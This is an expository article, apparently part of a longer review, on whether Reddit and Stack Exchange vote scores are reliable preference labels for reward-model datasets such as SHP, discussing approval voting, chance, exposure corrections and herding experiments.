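Readers who upvote both comments add one vote to each, so they don't affect the gap between the scores. The gap of 40 comes entirely from readers who liked only one of the comments. Elicited labels would also reflect the preferences of the other sixty, because a labeler who likes both responses still has to say which is better.

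Political scientists know this problem from approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most votes wins. In *Approval Voting*, Brams and Fishburn (1978) compared it with other single-ballot systems that don't ask voters to rank candidates. One of their tests came from the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others should win.

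Brams and Fishburn proved that approval voting meets Condorcet's test if every voter has dichotomous preferences. No other system of the kind they studied guarantees this. A voter with dichotomous preferences divides the candidates into a better and a worse group, and has no preference within either. The sixty readers in the example don't fit the condition if the thread also contains comments they dislike, since they then prefer B to A and A to the rest. Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, objected that dichotomous preferences are "a contrived and empirically unlikely assumption". The assumption seems no more likely to hold for readers of a thread with several good answers.

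Brams and Sanver (2006) give an even smaller example in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*. Two voters approve of candidates *a* and *b* but prefer *a*, while a third approves of *b* and *c* but not *a*. Candidate *b* gets three approvals and *a* gets two, yet *a* would win a head-to-head vote by two to one. Brams and Sanver conclude that approvals and rankings are different kinds of information and that neither can be worked out from the other.

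These examples prove that the less preferred comment can score higher, but not that it often does. Brams and Fishburn reviewed computer simulations of elections with sincere voters who ranked every candidate. Approval voting picked Condorcet's winner about as often as the other voting systems without ranked ballots, or more often. Errors should be rarer still when one comment is good and the other is poor, because most readers will upvote only the good one. The risk is greatest when both comments are good, and SHP's minimum score excludes many of the pairs with a poor one.

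A developer might also want the answer with the widest approval. An answer that everyone finds useful may be a better target for a general assistant than one a narrow majority likes slightly more. Brams and Sanver warn that the most approved candidate may be "bland or inoffensive". Either target is defensible, but a reward model trained on scores learns approval, while its output in the Bradley-Terry formula is meant to give the chance of winning a direct comparison.

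Reddit and Stack Exchange also allow downvotes, which ordinary approval voting doesn't. Alcantud and Laruelle (2014), in *Dis&approval voting*, studied a rule that subtracts disapprovals from approvals, and they note that a voter's zero can mean indifference or not knowing enough to judge. Under this rule, a candidate with one approval and five zeros beats a candidate with three approvals and three disapprovals, by 1 to 0. If approvals counted double, the divisive candidate would win by 3 to 2. The winner therefore depends on how much weight a downvote gets, which the two sites chose for their own purposes. Their zeros are also harder to interpret than those in an election, where every candidate is on the ballot, because the people who didn't vote on a Reddit comment include everyone who never saw it.

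### Score ratios and chance

A score ratio is less reliable when the scores are small. For example, Reddit scores of 4 and 2 represent three net votes against one. If there were no downvotes, and the two comments were equally good and equally visible, each of the four votes was as likely to go to one comment as to the other, like a coin flip. Of the 16 possible outcomes of four flips, six are 2–2 splits and ten are 3–1 or 4–0, so a split at least as uneven as the one observed would happen 62.5% of the time by chance alone.

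The table repeats the calculation for larger scores with the same ratio.

| Reddit scores | Net votes | Score ratio | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 2 | 62.5% |
| 20 and 10 | 19 and 9 | 2 | 8.7% |
| 40 and 20 | 39 and 19 | 2 | About 1% |
| 400 and 200 | 399 and 199 | 2 | Less than one in a trillion |

A filter that requires a ratio of at least 2 treats all four pairs alike, and ranking by ratio can put pairs in the wrong order. The Stack Exchange pair about anonymous review had a higher ratio than the raspberry pair, but its votes split only 5 to 2, and seven coin flips give a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. The raspberry pair's scores of 340 and 166 could not plausibly be due to chance.

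A better measure of certainty divides the difference in net votes by the square root of the total number of votes:

z = (net votes of A − net votes of B) / √(all votes on A and B)

If the comments are equally good and equally visible, z will usually be between −2 and 2. It is 1 when one comment has three upvotes and the other has one, and about 8 when they have 399 and 199. The vote total used to calculate z has to include downvotes, which a score doesn't show separately. If both comments in the first pair also had 20 upvotes and 20 downvotes, their scores would still be 4 and 2, but z would fall to about 0.2. SHP gives the share of upvotes for each post but not for its comments, so its users can calculate z only by assuming there were no downvotes, which makes the labels look more certain than they are.

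The ratio is more useful for judging exposure. If exposure alone explains why a later comment has 399 net votes and an earlier one has 199, slightly more than twice as many people must have seen the later comment. Large vote counts can rule out chance but not this difference in exposure, so a developer has reason to check both the ratio and the number of votes.

### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy for unequal exposure is time matching, or comparing only comments posted at about the same time. Either comment can win, so the label no longer always favors the later one. The method assumes that comments of the same age had about the same exposure, which may not hold if one quickly moved up the page. On Hacker News, a site for technology links, Stoddard looked at articles that entered the main ranking within 30 minutes of submission with exactly three upvotes. Those that started on the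 first page ended with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that started on the second. Time matching also discards most pairs, particularly in slow threads.

Requiring a minimum number of votes reduces errors due to chance if voters judged independently. It doesn't correct for differences in exposure, and may favor widely seen comments, since those reach the minimum more easily.

Another approach is to model the votes as counts and estimate the effect of exposure. Stoddard used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events in a fixed period:

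expected votes in a period = exp(position effect + quality + a × age + b × log(score))

The terms are added inside the exponential, so their effects on the vote count are multiplied together. If one position gets twice the views of another, any post should collect votes twice as fast there. The model can separate position from quality because the data include the same post at different positions. Changes in a post's voting rate as it moves help to reveal the position effects, and the model attributes the remaining differences between posts to quality. For Reddit, Stoddard then multiplied the predicted number of votes by the difference between the post's upvote and downvote shares to get the expected growth in its score.

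Fitting the model required recording positions and votes every ten minutes for about two weeks. A dataset like SHP, with one final score per comment, doesn't contain enough information to fit it. The model assumes that position affects every post in the same proportion. Stoddard found that real votes varied more than a Poisson model predicts. In r/news and r/pics, the full model implied that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50, so Stoddard dropped the score term for those two subreddits. Stoddard also excluded posts that disappeared almost at once because they had too few observations, although some may have been very good.

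Joachims and colleagues developed a different correction for search clicks, called inverse propensity weighting. It weights each click by 1 divided by the propensity, which is the probability that a user saw the result. A click on a result that 10% of users saw counts as ten clicks, because it also represents similar users who didn't look that far down the page.

To apply this to the comments in the first table, suppose 2,000 people visited the thread. Half of them saw the early comment, so its 30 votes become 30 / 0.5 = 60. The comment with 400 views has a propensity of 0.2, so its 20 votes become 100. The comment with 700 views also rises to 100, while the comment everybody saw stays at 40. All three comparisons with the early comment are now correct, including the one that SHP would have dropped.

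The correction works because a comment seen by a fraction p of visitors gets, on average, p times the votes it would get if all of them saw it, so dividing its votes by p corrects for the difference. Joachims and colleagues show that the result is unbiased if two conditions hold. First, every relevant item must have some chance of being seen, since no weight can recover votes on a comment nobody saw. Second, the propensities must depend only on information the researcher has.

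To estimate the propensities on a search engine for scientific articles, they spent seven days swapping the top result with one at a random position down to 21st. The drop in clicks on the moved result showed how much less often people looked at the lower position. Reddit could run this experiment on its comments, but outside researchers can't reorder them, so they would have to infer propensities from repeated snapshots of a thread, much as Stoddard did for posts.

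Inaccurate propensity estimates can still help if they are too high rather than too low. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could make the model worse because a few clicks then got very large weights. For example, one vote on a comment with an estimated propensity of 0.01 counts as 100 votes. A common precaution is to set a floor, such as 0.1, so that no vote counts as more than ten. The floor adds some bias but reduces noise, and it helped when there was little training data.

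The basic version of the method corrects only for whether people saw an item. Joachims and colleagues say it can be extended to cover users who think better of a result because it ranks highly. Reddit votes would need a similar extension for the influence of visible scores. Even with perfect weights, the method would recover only approval rates. Among the hundred readers who all saw both comments, those rates are 100% for A and 60% for B, though most of those readers prefer B.

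## Experiments that changed or randomized votes

A comment may have a high score because it is good or because earlier votes made it look good. Researchers can separate these two causes by adding votes to randomly chosen comments. Because the choice is random, any later difference between these comments and the others comes from the added vote and not from the comments' quality.

### Random first votes on a news site

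*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The experiment ran for five months on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit and covered 101,281 comments. Each comment was randomly given an upvote, a downvote or no vote as soon as it appeared.

The next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next person to see an untouched one. Final scores were 25% higher on average, and the comments were 30% more likely to reach 10, a high score on a site where the mean was 1.9, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*. A 25% increase on a mean of 1.9 is about half a point, which is less than the planted vote itself, so the 25% presumably excludes that vote.

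Planted downvotes also led to more downvotes, but they led to even more upvotes, apparently from readers who thought the comment didn't deserve its low score. As a result, the final scores were about the same as those of untouched comments.

The site listed comments by time rather than score, so a planted vote didn't move a comment up the page. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of herding than any experiment an outsider could run on Reddit.

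MIT News reported herding on upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". The result for IT is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses Stack Overflow's votes, although comments on IT news are not answers to programming questions. The sociologist Duncan Watts asked whether the bias toward positive votes was specific to this site.

### Random votes on Reddit

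Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, got a different result on Reddit itself. From September 2013 to January 2014, they ran a program that picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. A second program did the same with the newest comment on a post that was rising in popularity. The programs voted after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the researchers recorded the final scores and subtracted their own votes.

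| | Posts | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number in the experiment | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Effect of an upvote on the mean final score | +11% | No significant effect |
| Effect of a downvote on the mean final score | −5% | −37% |
| Largest effect on the chance of reaching 2,000 | 25% higher after an upvote | 47% lower after a downvote |

For comments, which make up the preference pairs, this is the reverse of what Muchnik and colleagues found. The difference is probably due to Reddit using votes to order comments and, by default, showing only the top 200. A single early downvote could push a new comment out of sight before anyone could offset it. The experiment therefore measured herding and lost exposure together, and Glenski and Weninger couldn't separate them because they did not record where each comment stood on the page.

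The timing of the vote made little difference for posts, but for comments the effect faded if the vote came half an hour or an hour after the comment. The effect also varied between communities. Among the 500 subreddits with the most posts in the experiment, upvotes had a significant effect on posts in 22%, and downvotes did in about the same share. A single correction for all of Reddit would therefore be wrong for most subreddits.

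The 37% figure calls for caution because a few very high scores dominate the averages, while most comments never get a vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier paper on the post experiment, reported that an upvote left the median post's score unchanged at 2 and a downvote lowered it to 1.

The comment groups are also suspiciously unequal. The program was supposed to choose each treatment equally often, which should have put about 32,000 comments in each group, give or take a few hundred. Instead, 35,704 comments got an upvote and 28,952 were left alone. Either the assignment wasn't equal or more comments went missing from some groups than from others, and the missing comments may not be typical. The post groups don't have this problem.

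The sample came from all kinds of subreddits and could include replies deep in a thread, while SHP uses only direct replies to posts in 18 subreddits.

### Parallel music markets

Planting a vote shows the effect of that one vote, but researchers need to repeat the same process more than once to see how differently a whole set of scores could have turned out. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) did this with 48 songs by unknown bands and 14,341 participants, recruited mostly from a website for teenagers.

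Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them, and could then download them. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided into eight "worlds" and also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads. Downloads by participants who saw no counts served as the measure of a song's quality.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the worlds with visible counts listed the most downloaded songs first. Visible counts made success more unequal in all eight worlds of each experiment, and the same song did well in some worlds and badly in others. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Even so, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. The ranks of the songs in the middle were the least predictable.

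If votes on answers work the same way, herding is unlikely to put a terrible answer above an excellent one, but it could easily decide the order of two decent answers. SHP has many pairs of decent answers because it requires a minimum score. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets than in their experiment because real markets have advertising and critics. Advertising and critics matter little for a Reddit comment, so that argument may not apply to Reddit.

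It is less clear how long a false lead lasts. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed participants inverted download counts, so that the least popular songs seemed the most popular. This weakened the link between appeal and popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. But the best songs eventually recovered, and a 2022 reanalysis of the original experiment found that popularity moved closer to appeal as downloads accumulated. Many Reddit threads go quiet after a few dozen votes, which may be too soon for such a correction.

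*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reran a 2006 song-choice experiment with AI agents in place of people. Agents based on 13 language models chose from 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics of four, and decided which to recommend. When the agents could see earlier recommendations, their choices moved away from their independent judgments about nine times as much as people's had with songs in random order, and four times as much with the most popular songs first. The human figures come from the 2006 data. The results suggest that a developer who replaces votes with the judgments of AI models should not let the models see each other's judgments.

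Hashemi and colleagues also looked at how well the choices of the first 30 participants in each human world predicted a song's later popularity. Those choices predicted it better than the song's appeal did only in the second experiment, which listed the most downloaded songs first. Perhaps the order of the list mattered more than the download counts beside the songs.

### Changing the order and hiding the votes

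Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, tested the effect of story order separately from the effect of seeing votes. They showed 1,518 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, a list of 100 science stories and asked them to recommend some. The workers saw no votes, and the groups differed only in the order of the stories.

In one group, each person saw the stories in a new random order. The share of this group that recommended a story was the measure of its appeal. A story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one lower down. The table shows the correlation between appeal and votes in the other groups, where 1 would be a perfect match.

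| Order of the stories | Correlation between votes and appeal |
| --- | --- |
| Same order for everyone | 0.36 |
| The same order, reversed | 0.35 |
| Most votes first (two runs) | 0.53 and 0.56 |
| Most recent vote first (two runs) | 0.69 and 0.70 |

When stories were sorted by number of votes, the order almost stopped changing after about 50 people, and stories near the top kept collecting votes because of their position. Among the most appealing quarter of stories, the correlation between votes in the two runs was 0.34, compared with 0.81 when stories were sorted by most recent vote. So ranking by votes can produce arbitrary winners without any herding. This matters for Stack Exchange, which lists answers by score. Position bias may also explain some of the unpredictability in the second music experiment.

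Hogg and Lerman (2014) made the vote counts visible in a follow-up, *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*. After they accounted for a story's position and content, the counts affected its popularity about half as much as either of those factors did.

Both experiments paid people to vote. In the first, workers earned 12 cents, and the software prompted them to continue if they tried to stop before taking five actions. The researchers excluded everyone who recommended more than 20 stories, which removed over a thousand of the 2,643 people who finished. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) argues that simulations on Mechanical Turk don't reproduce the conditions in which people vote on a real site. The fivefold advantage of the top position is therefore a poor estimate of the effect's size on Reddit, though the top position probably has some advantage there too.

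### Which labels could flip

These results allow a rough calculation of how many preference labels an arbitrary early vote could reverse. Suppose the winner of a pair got a lucky first upvote that raised its final score by 25%, as on the news site, and the loser did not. Without that upvote, the winner's score would have been its actual score divided by 1.25, so the label would flip if the winner's actual score was less than 1.25 times the loser's.

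Suppose instead that the loser got an unlucky first downvote that lowered its score by 37.4%, as on Reddit. Dividing its score by 0.626 reverses the loss, and the label flips if the winner's original score was less than about 1.6 times the loser's. If both happened, the limit is 1.25 / 0.626, or almost exactly 2. The table leaves out the early votes, which hardly matter at these scores.

| Final scores | Score ratio | Without the boost to the winner | Without the loss to the loser | Without either |
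| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 and 20 | 1.1 | 18 and 20, flips | 22 and 32, flips | 18 and 32, flips |
| 30 and 20 | 1.5 | 24 and 20, holds | 30 and 32, flips | 24 and 32, flips |
| 36 and 20 | 1.8 | 29 and 20, holds | 36 and 32, holds | 29 and 32, flips |
| 340 and 166 | 2.05 | 272 and 166, holds | 340 and 265, holds | 272 and 265, holds |

The last row is the raspberry pair from r/AskCulinary, which barely keeps its label. A minimum ratio of 2, which Stanford suggested for a different reason, is enough to keep labels from changing under average-sized pushes in both directions. The last column combines effects from two different sites, so it is closer to a bad case than to a typical one.

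When scores are small, an early vote can decide which comment wins even if the winner's score is twice the loser's. If two Reddit comments score 4 and 2, and the lower one got an arbitrary early downvote, removing that vote raises its score to 3, and reversing the 37.4% loss raises it to 4.8, which is higher than 4.

The calculation also applies the average gain to every comment. An average gain of about half a point could mean that 95% of comments gained nothing and 5% gained 9.5 points. A comment among that 5% that would have scored 2 then scores 11.5, almost four times the score of a better comment at 3. No practical ratio threshold would exclude this pair. The effects on Reddit were uneven. Glenski and Weninger found that planted votes made the most difference toward the top of the range of scores, for both posts and comments.

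Most early votes aren't arbitrary. If the better comment usually gets the first upvote, herding leaves the label correct but exaggerates the gap in scores, as visible counts did for popular songs. This is less harmful for a developer who uses only the label than for one who treats the score ratio as the strength of the preference.

Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide the scores of new comments for a set time, to reduce what it called bandwagon voting. This should weaken herding, but it doesn't remove position bias if the hidden scores still determine the order. SHP has no field that shows whether a comment's score was hidden, so its users can't compare comments with hidden scores to those with visible ones.

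### Did the preference change, or only the vote?

Stanford concedes that SHP's labels may not match the preferences that adding up independent votes would have produced. It cites the news-site experiment and thanks Greg Stoddard, who modeled votes on Reddit posts, for raising the point. It warns that a model trained on SHP may not work well where people's preferences are combined differently. It also leaves open whether herding changes a person's preference permanently or temporarily.

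There is some evidence that planted votes change how people vote as well as how many vote. A planted upvote could raise scores just by attracting people who upvote everything. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team followed the same users over time to test for this. They found little sign that the planted votes brought in a different kind of voter, but the same groups of users cast a larger share of upvotes, which the team calls opinion change.

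In Hogg and Lerman's experiment, people recommended 50% of the stories they opened when recommendation counts were hidden and 66% when the counts were visible. People also opened fewer stories when they could see the counts, so they may have chosen better ones, but Hogg and Lerman conclude that preferences did change.

In both cases, the evidence that an opinion changed is another vote. Someone who upvotes a comment because 200 others did may think it is better than another comment, or may just be going along with the other voters. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask the same people to compare the two comments again later, with the scores hidden.

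If seeing a score changed only how people voted, the label misrepresents what they preferred. If it also changed their preference, the label is right about them but may still be wrong for someone who asks a language model a question and sees the answer with no score beside it.

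## Observational studies of timing, position and visibility

Site records contain millions of votes cast under normal conditions, but they are harder to interpret than experiments. Good answers tend to collect early votes and move up the page, so when top answers get more votes, researchers still have to work out how much of the difference comes from position and how much from quality.

### Good links that Reddit overlooked

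Eric Gilbert's students at Georgia Tech complained that their links got little attention on Reddit, then became popular when someone else posted them. His paper *Widespread Underprovision on Reddit* (2013) examined how often this happens. Nieman Lab reported that 52% of the links that reached Reddit's front page had already been posted by a different user.

The link was the same each time, so the time of day, the subreddit and the title could explain the difference, but the link's quality can't. Gilbert found that most reposts had a new title, though most also kept most of the original words. Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, replied that "truly remarkable stuff" has no problem getting noticed, and that a link that succeeds on its third try isn't necessarily a failure for readers.

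*Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored* (2015) reports a similar figure, but for all posts from August 2014, good and bad. About 52% of them ended with a score of 1 or less. These include posts with mostly downvotes, so users had seen and disliked some of the "ignored" posts.

Reposting corrects some of these mistakes. Stoddard looked at 61,110 YouTube videos posted to r/videos in 2012. Users posted videos with more than a million YouTube views 3.6 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for all videos. Of the videos with over a million views that eventually did well on Reddit, only 59% succeeded on the first attempt, and the rest succeeded only after being reposted.

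Comments rarely get a second chance like this, because people seldom repost someone else's overlooked answer in the same thread. Since SHP leaves out comments that got no votes, the greater risk to its labels is that a good early comment gets a vote or two, drops out of readers' view, and ends up with a lower score than a later one.

### How closely scores follow quality

The main evidence in favor of votes also comes from Stoddard, who used repeated snapshots of Reddit and Hacker News to estimate the score each post would have had with equal exposure.

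Neither site had an independent measure of quality to check these estimates against, so Stoddard tested a version of the method on the song experiment by Salganik and colleagues. The test used downloads from the eight worlds with visible counts to predict downloads in the group that saw songs in random order without counts. The predictions were too low by about the same factor for every song, so the method recovered the songs' relative appeal well.

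The table gives the rank correlation between estimated quality and final score, where 1 means that both rank the posts identically. The third column converts this correlation into a rough chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen posts is also the better one. The conversion assumes that quality and score have a bell-shaped joint distribution.

| Source | Correlation of quality with score | Chance that the higher score marks the better item | Correlation of quality with estimated views |
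| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacker News | 0.80 | 80% | 0.49 |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 | 78% | 0.81 |
| r/videos | 0.63 | 72% | 0.70 |
| r/pics | 0.63 | 72% | 0.77 |
| r/news | 0.59 | 71% | 0.75 |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 | 69% | 0.70 |
| Song experiment | 0.57 | 70% | 0.35 |

Stoddard concluded that popularity reflects quality better than earlier experiments had suggested. Few mediocre posts became top posts, and few excellent ones ended with low scores. This is partly because better posts on Reddit also got more views (last column), so unequal exposure often exaggerated a real difference in quality instead of creating a false one.

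Even so, a label based on score alone would be wrong for roughly 20% to 31% of random pairs. The error rate should be lower for pairs with a large gap in score and higher for pairs with close scores.

The correlations may also be too high. Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that make up the score, so a lucky run of votes raises both. The model for r/news and r/pics had no term for the influence of visible scores, so any herding there could count as quality. The song data made the test easier because each song had eight separate histories, while a Reddit post has only one.

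The sample was favorable too, since it left out posts that disappeared quickly. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. The median Reddit post in the study had 38 votes. Stoddard excluded discussion subreddits and studied posts rather than comments. The results therefore apply better to links with many votes than to two answers with scores of 5 and 2.

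Stoddard later worked with Maria Glenski and others on GuessTheKarma, a game that asked people to compare 400 pairs of images without seeing votes or rankings. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* reports that Reddit scores were not very good predictors of people's choices. The game is a more direct test than a statistical estimate, though it didn't test votes on answers either.

Repeating the original study would be difficult because Reddit stopped showing separate counts of upvotes and downvotes in June 2014. Stoddard writes that after that change, getting the share of upvotes for 1,000 posts took 1,000 requests instead of one, which made regular snapshots impossible within Reddit's limits.

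### What Stack Exchange voters go by

Stack Exchange's public records include when each vote took place. In *The myopia of crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2017) used these records to study votes in 250 of the network's communities from 2009 to 2014, including more than 28 million votes on technical sites. They kept only questions with at least two answers, one of them accepted. For each vote, they recorded features of the answers just beforehand, including each answer's position, length, score, age and author's reputation. They then fitted a model to predict which answer would get the vote.

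An answer's position on the page and its share of the page's words had the strongest associations with voting. Word count itself had a slightly negative association, so length relative to the other answers seems to be what matters. The author's reputation, the number of hyperlinks and the readability of the text mattered little.

Burghardt and colleagues' model of which answers get votes became more accurate as the number of answers on a page grew. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model would rate an answer that got a vote above one that didn't, so guessing would score 50%. On technical sites, accuracy reached about 90% on pages with many answers, where a model that used only the order of the answers did almost as well. The researchers suggest that people with a lot to read stop comparing answers and rely on shortcuts. Another possibility is that people who vote later, when there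 are more answers, are less careful.

The top answer may be at the top because it is the best. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in a preprint with the same main title, argued against this explanation on the grounds that position would not matter more on longer pages if it were only a sign of quality. The 2017 version weakens this argument. It states that the effect of position grew with page length because of how the researchers scaled the variable, and that without this scaling it would shrink.

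*Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) gives better support, from an experiment in which paid workers chose among answers shown in arbitrary order on an imitation of Stack Exchange. Even a slightly better position raised an answer's chance of being chosen by up to 30% compared with random order. The relationship between position and votes also resembled the one on the real site, although position in the experiment was unrelated to quality.

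People were also more likely to vote for an answer after the asker accepted it than before, and the difference grew with the number of answers. The answer's text usually had not changed, so the accepted mark itself appears to attract votes. Where acceptance moves an answer to the top of the page, some of the extra votes may come from the new position.

Askers followed position and length even more closely than voters did. Burghardt and colleagues therefore doubt that acceptance is a good measure of quality, and suggest that the highest-scoring answer may be a better standard. The 2016 preprint found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between score and acceptance. A rule like Anthropic's, which gives accepted answers an extra level, adds information that votes don't contain, but some of that information may reflect the answer's position when the asker saw it.

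### Separating influence from quality

If an answer gets three quick upvotes and then thirty more, the first three may have caused some of the others, or all 33 voters may simply have liked it. Himel Dev, Karrie Karahalios and Hari Sundaram tried to separate these explanations in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*. They used instrumental variables, a method that economists have used to estimate how much education raises earnings. It works like this:

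1. Find something that changes an answer's early votes but has nothing to do with how good the answer is. This is the instrument. Dev and colleagues used how late the answer arrived, because late answers miss some of the early voting.
2. Use the instrument to predict each answer's early votes. The prediction leaves out the part of the early vote that comes from quality.
3. Check whether answers with more predicted early votes also get more votes later. If they do, and the instrument is sound, the early votes caused the difference.

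Suppose that first and second answers are equally good on average, but first answers get four early votes and second answers get two. Later, first answers get another ten votes and second answers get another nine. The two extra early votes led to one extra later vote, so each extra early vote added half a later vote on average.

Early votes and an answer's position normally change together because Stack Exchange ranks answers by score. To separate their effects, Dev and colleagues used two instrumental variables: the time between question and answer, and the order in which the answers arrived. They studied three Stack Exchange sites, on English, mathematics and general computing (Super User). The table shows their estimates when "early" means the first 5% of votes on a question's answers. A simple regression does not correct for answer quality.

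| Site | Early votes, simple regression | Early votes, with instruments | Position, simple regression | Position, with instruments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

The corrected effect of early votes is about half the simple estimate on all three sites. About half of the apparent herding came from good answers attracting votes both early and late, but the early votes also had an influence of their own.

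The position results are less certain. Dev and colleagues conclude that simple regression underestimates the advantage of a high position. But in their worked example, they number answers from the top down, starting at 1. Unless they reversed this scale before the regression, a positive estimate would mean that lower answers gained more votes.

The method also assumes that late answers are no worse than early ones, apart from differences the researchers controlled for, and nobody can test this with the data. If experts tend to answer first, early answers will keep getting votes because they are better, and the method will wrongly attribute those later votes to the early ones. Dev and colleagues adjusted for the answerer's reputation to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that reputation is an imperfect measure of expertise.

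### Well-known authors

Stack Exchange shows an author's reputation and badges (gold, silver and bronze awards, with gold the rarest) beside each answer. Popular authors may get more votes because readers notice their reputation and badges, or because their answers are better.

To separate the effect of status from that of skill, Dev and colleagues used the popularity of the questions an author had already answered. A question that attracts many readers brings its answerers more votes and badges without making them more skilled. They found that reputation points had only a small effect on the score of a new answer, but gold badges had a substantial one, 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as simple regression suggested. The effect was about twice as large on the English site as on the mathematics site, perhaps because readers rely more on status where answers are harder to check.

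Dev and colleagues did not use the number of answers a person had written as their instrument, because practice may improve someone's answers. But the instrument they chose, popularity, adds up the views, comments and other activity on all of an author's past questions, and these totals also grow with every answer. The badge effect may therefore partly reflect real skill.

The finding is compatible with the small role for reputation that Burghardt and colleagues reported, since they studied reputation points, not badges. Dev and colleagues cite a 2017 Reddit study by Yuyang Liang, who found that people with more comment karma tend to write higher-rated comments. Good writers would produce this correlation even if nobody looked at the username.

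### The advantage of answering first

An early answer on Stack Exchange has more time to collect votes, and it needs only one upvote to rank above a new answer that starts at zero. The head start can be considerable. In the 2016 preprint, the median first answer arrived 2.8 hours after the question, while the median accepted answer took 4.5 hours. Voting is even more concentrated on Reddit and Hacker News, where Stoddard found that more than 95% of articles had received over 90% of their votes within 12 hours.

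Early answers may also be better. Burghardt and colleagues cite Anderson, Huttenlocher, Kleinberg and Leskovec (2012), who found that early answers on Stack Overflow tended to come from users with higher reputations and that askers tended to appreciate the first answer more.

When Burghardt and colleagues accounted for an answer's position, score and other features, the order in which it arrived made little difference. This suggests that the advantage of answering first comes mostly through the votes and position that an early answer gains, which Dev and colleagues had to assume.

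### How the sizes compare

In the observational study by Dev and colleagues, each early vote led to between 0.4 and 0.8 later votes, if the estimates are in votes rather than logarithms of votes. (They describe converting variables to logarithms only for the reputation models.) That is close to the randomized result from Muchnik and colleagues, in which a planted upvote on a news site added about half a point. Planted upvotes on Reddit comments had no significant effect, while planted downvotes did, so the agreement doesn't extend to every site or kind of vote.

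Estimates of the effect of position vary much more. In Lerman and Hogg's experiment, the top story in a list of 100 got about five times as much attention as a lower one. In the imitation of Stack Exchange, which measured choices between answers, the gain from position was up to 30%. Articles that started on the first page of Hacker News had a median score seven times that of articles that started on the second, but many Hacker News readers never go to the second page. None of these numbers is a reliable correction for position in a Reddit thread.

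Stoddard cites Krumme and colleagues' reanalysis of the song experiment, which suggests that position and visible counts may partly work in the same way. Visible download counts affected which songs people chose to hear, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If comments work like this, a high score brings a comment more readers without making each reader like it more. Hogg and Lerman found otherwise for science stories, so the question is open.

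### What the timing rule removes

The table compares SHP's timing rule with the biases in these studies.

| Possible reason for a higher score | What the timing rule does |
| --- | --- |
| More time to collect votes | Removes it as a reason for the win, but also drops pairs in which the earlier response won because it was better |
| A higher position on the page | Helps on Stack Exchange, where a later answer usually has to overtake from below; helps less on Reddit, where "best" can put a later comment on top before it has the higher score |
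| Acceptance by the asker | Leaves it in place |
| A well-known author | Leaves it in place |
| A burst of readers after both responses appeared | Leaves it in place, because the head start hardly matters if most voters arrive later |
| A visible score | Leaves it in place; once the later response is ahead, the higher number works in its favor |
| Taking up more of the page | Leaves it in place |

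Acceptance is a particular concern for SHP-2 because the dataset doesn't record it. A later answer can get more votes than an earlier one because the asker accepted it and other users then upvoted it too, and the pair would pass the timing rule.

A burst can also change who is voting. Stoddard notes that a post far down in r/news is probably seen only by people who visit that subreddit, while one at the top may reach Reddit's front page and a different audience. If a later comment gains most of its lead during such a burst, the label reflects the preferences of front-page visitors more than those of the community named in the dataset.

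More recent vote datasets don't solve these problems. LitBench, WorldPM and PrefPalette pair responses without using an estimate of how many people saw each one.

Stack Exchange records show when people voted, so a developer could partly correct for timing by counting only the votes cast after both answers were posted. Suppose the first answer gets 6 votes before the second appears, and then 10 more while the second gets 12. SHP-2 would drop this pair because the final scores are 16 and 12, but the second answer got more votes while both were available. If the first answer had got more votes in that period, the developer could keep the pair and label the first answer as the better one. This method removes the first answer's extra voting time, but that answer would still have benefited from its six-vote lead and higher position.

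## Who votes, and how communities differ

Even if a comment's timing and position had no effect on its score, the score would reflect only the tastes of the people who voted. Surveys describe Reddit's users well and Stack Overflow's users less precisely, but researchers know much less about which of those users vote.

### Reddit's users

Duggan and Smith (2013), in *6% of Online Adults are reddit Users*, found that men in the United States were twice as likely as women to use Reddit. About 15% of male internet users aged 18 to 29 used it, compared with 5% of women of the same age and 2% of internet users aged 50 and older. Stanford relied on this telephone survey to describe the people who cast the votes in SHP.

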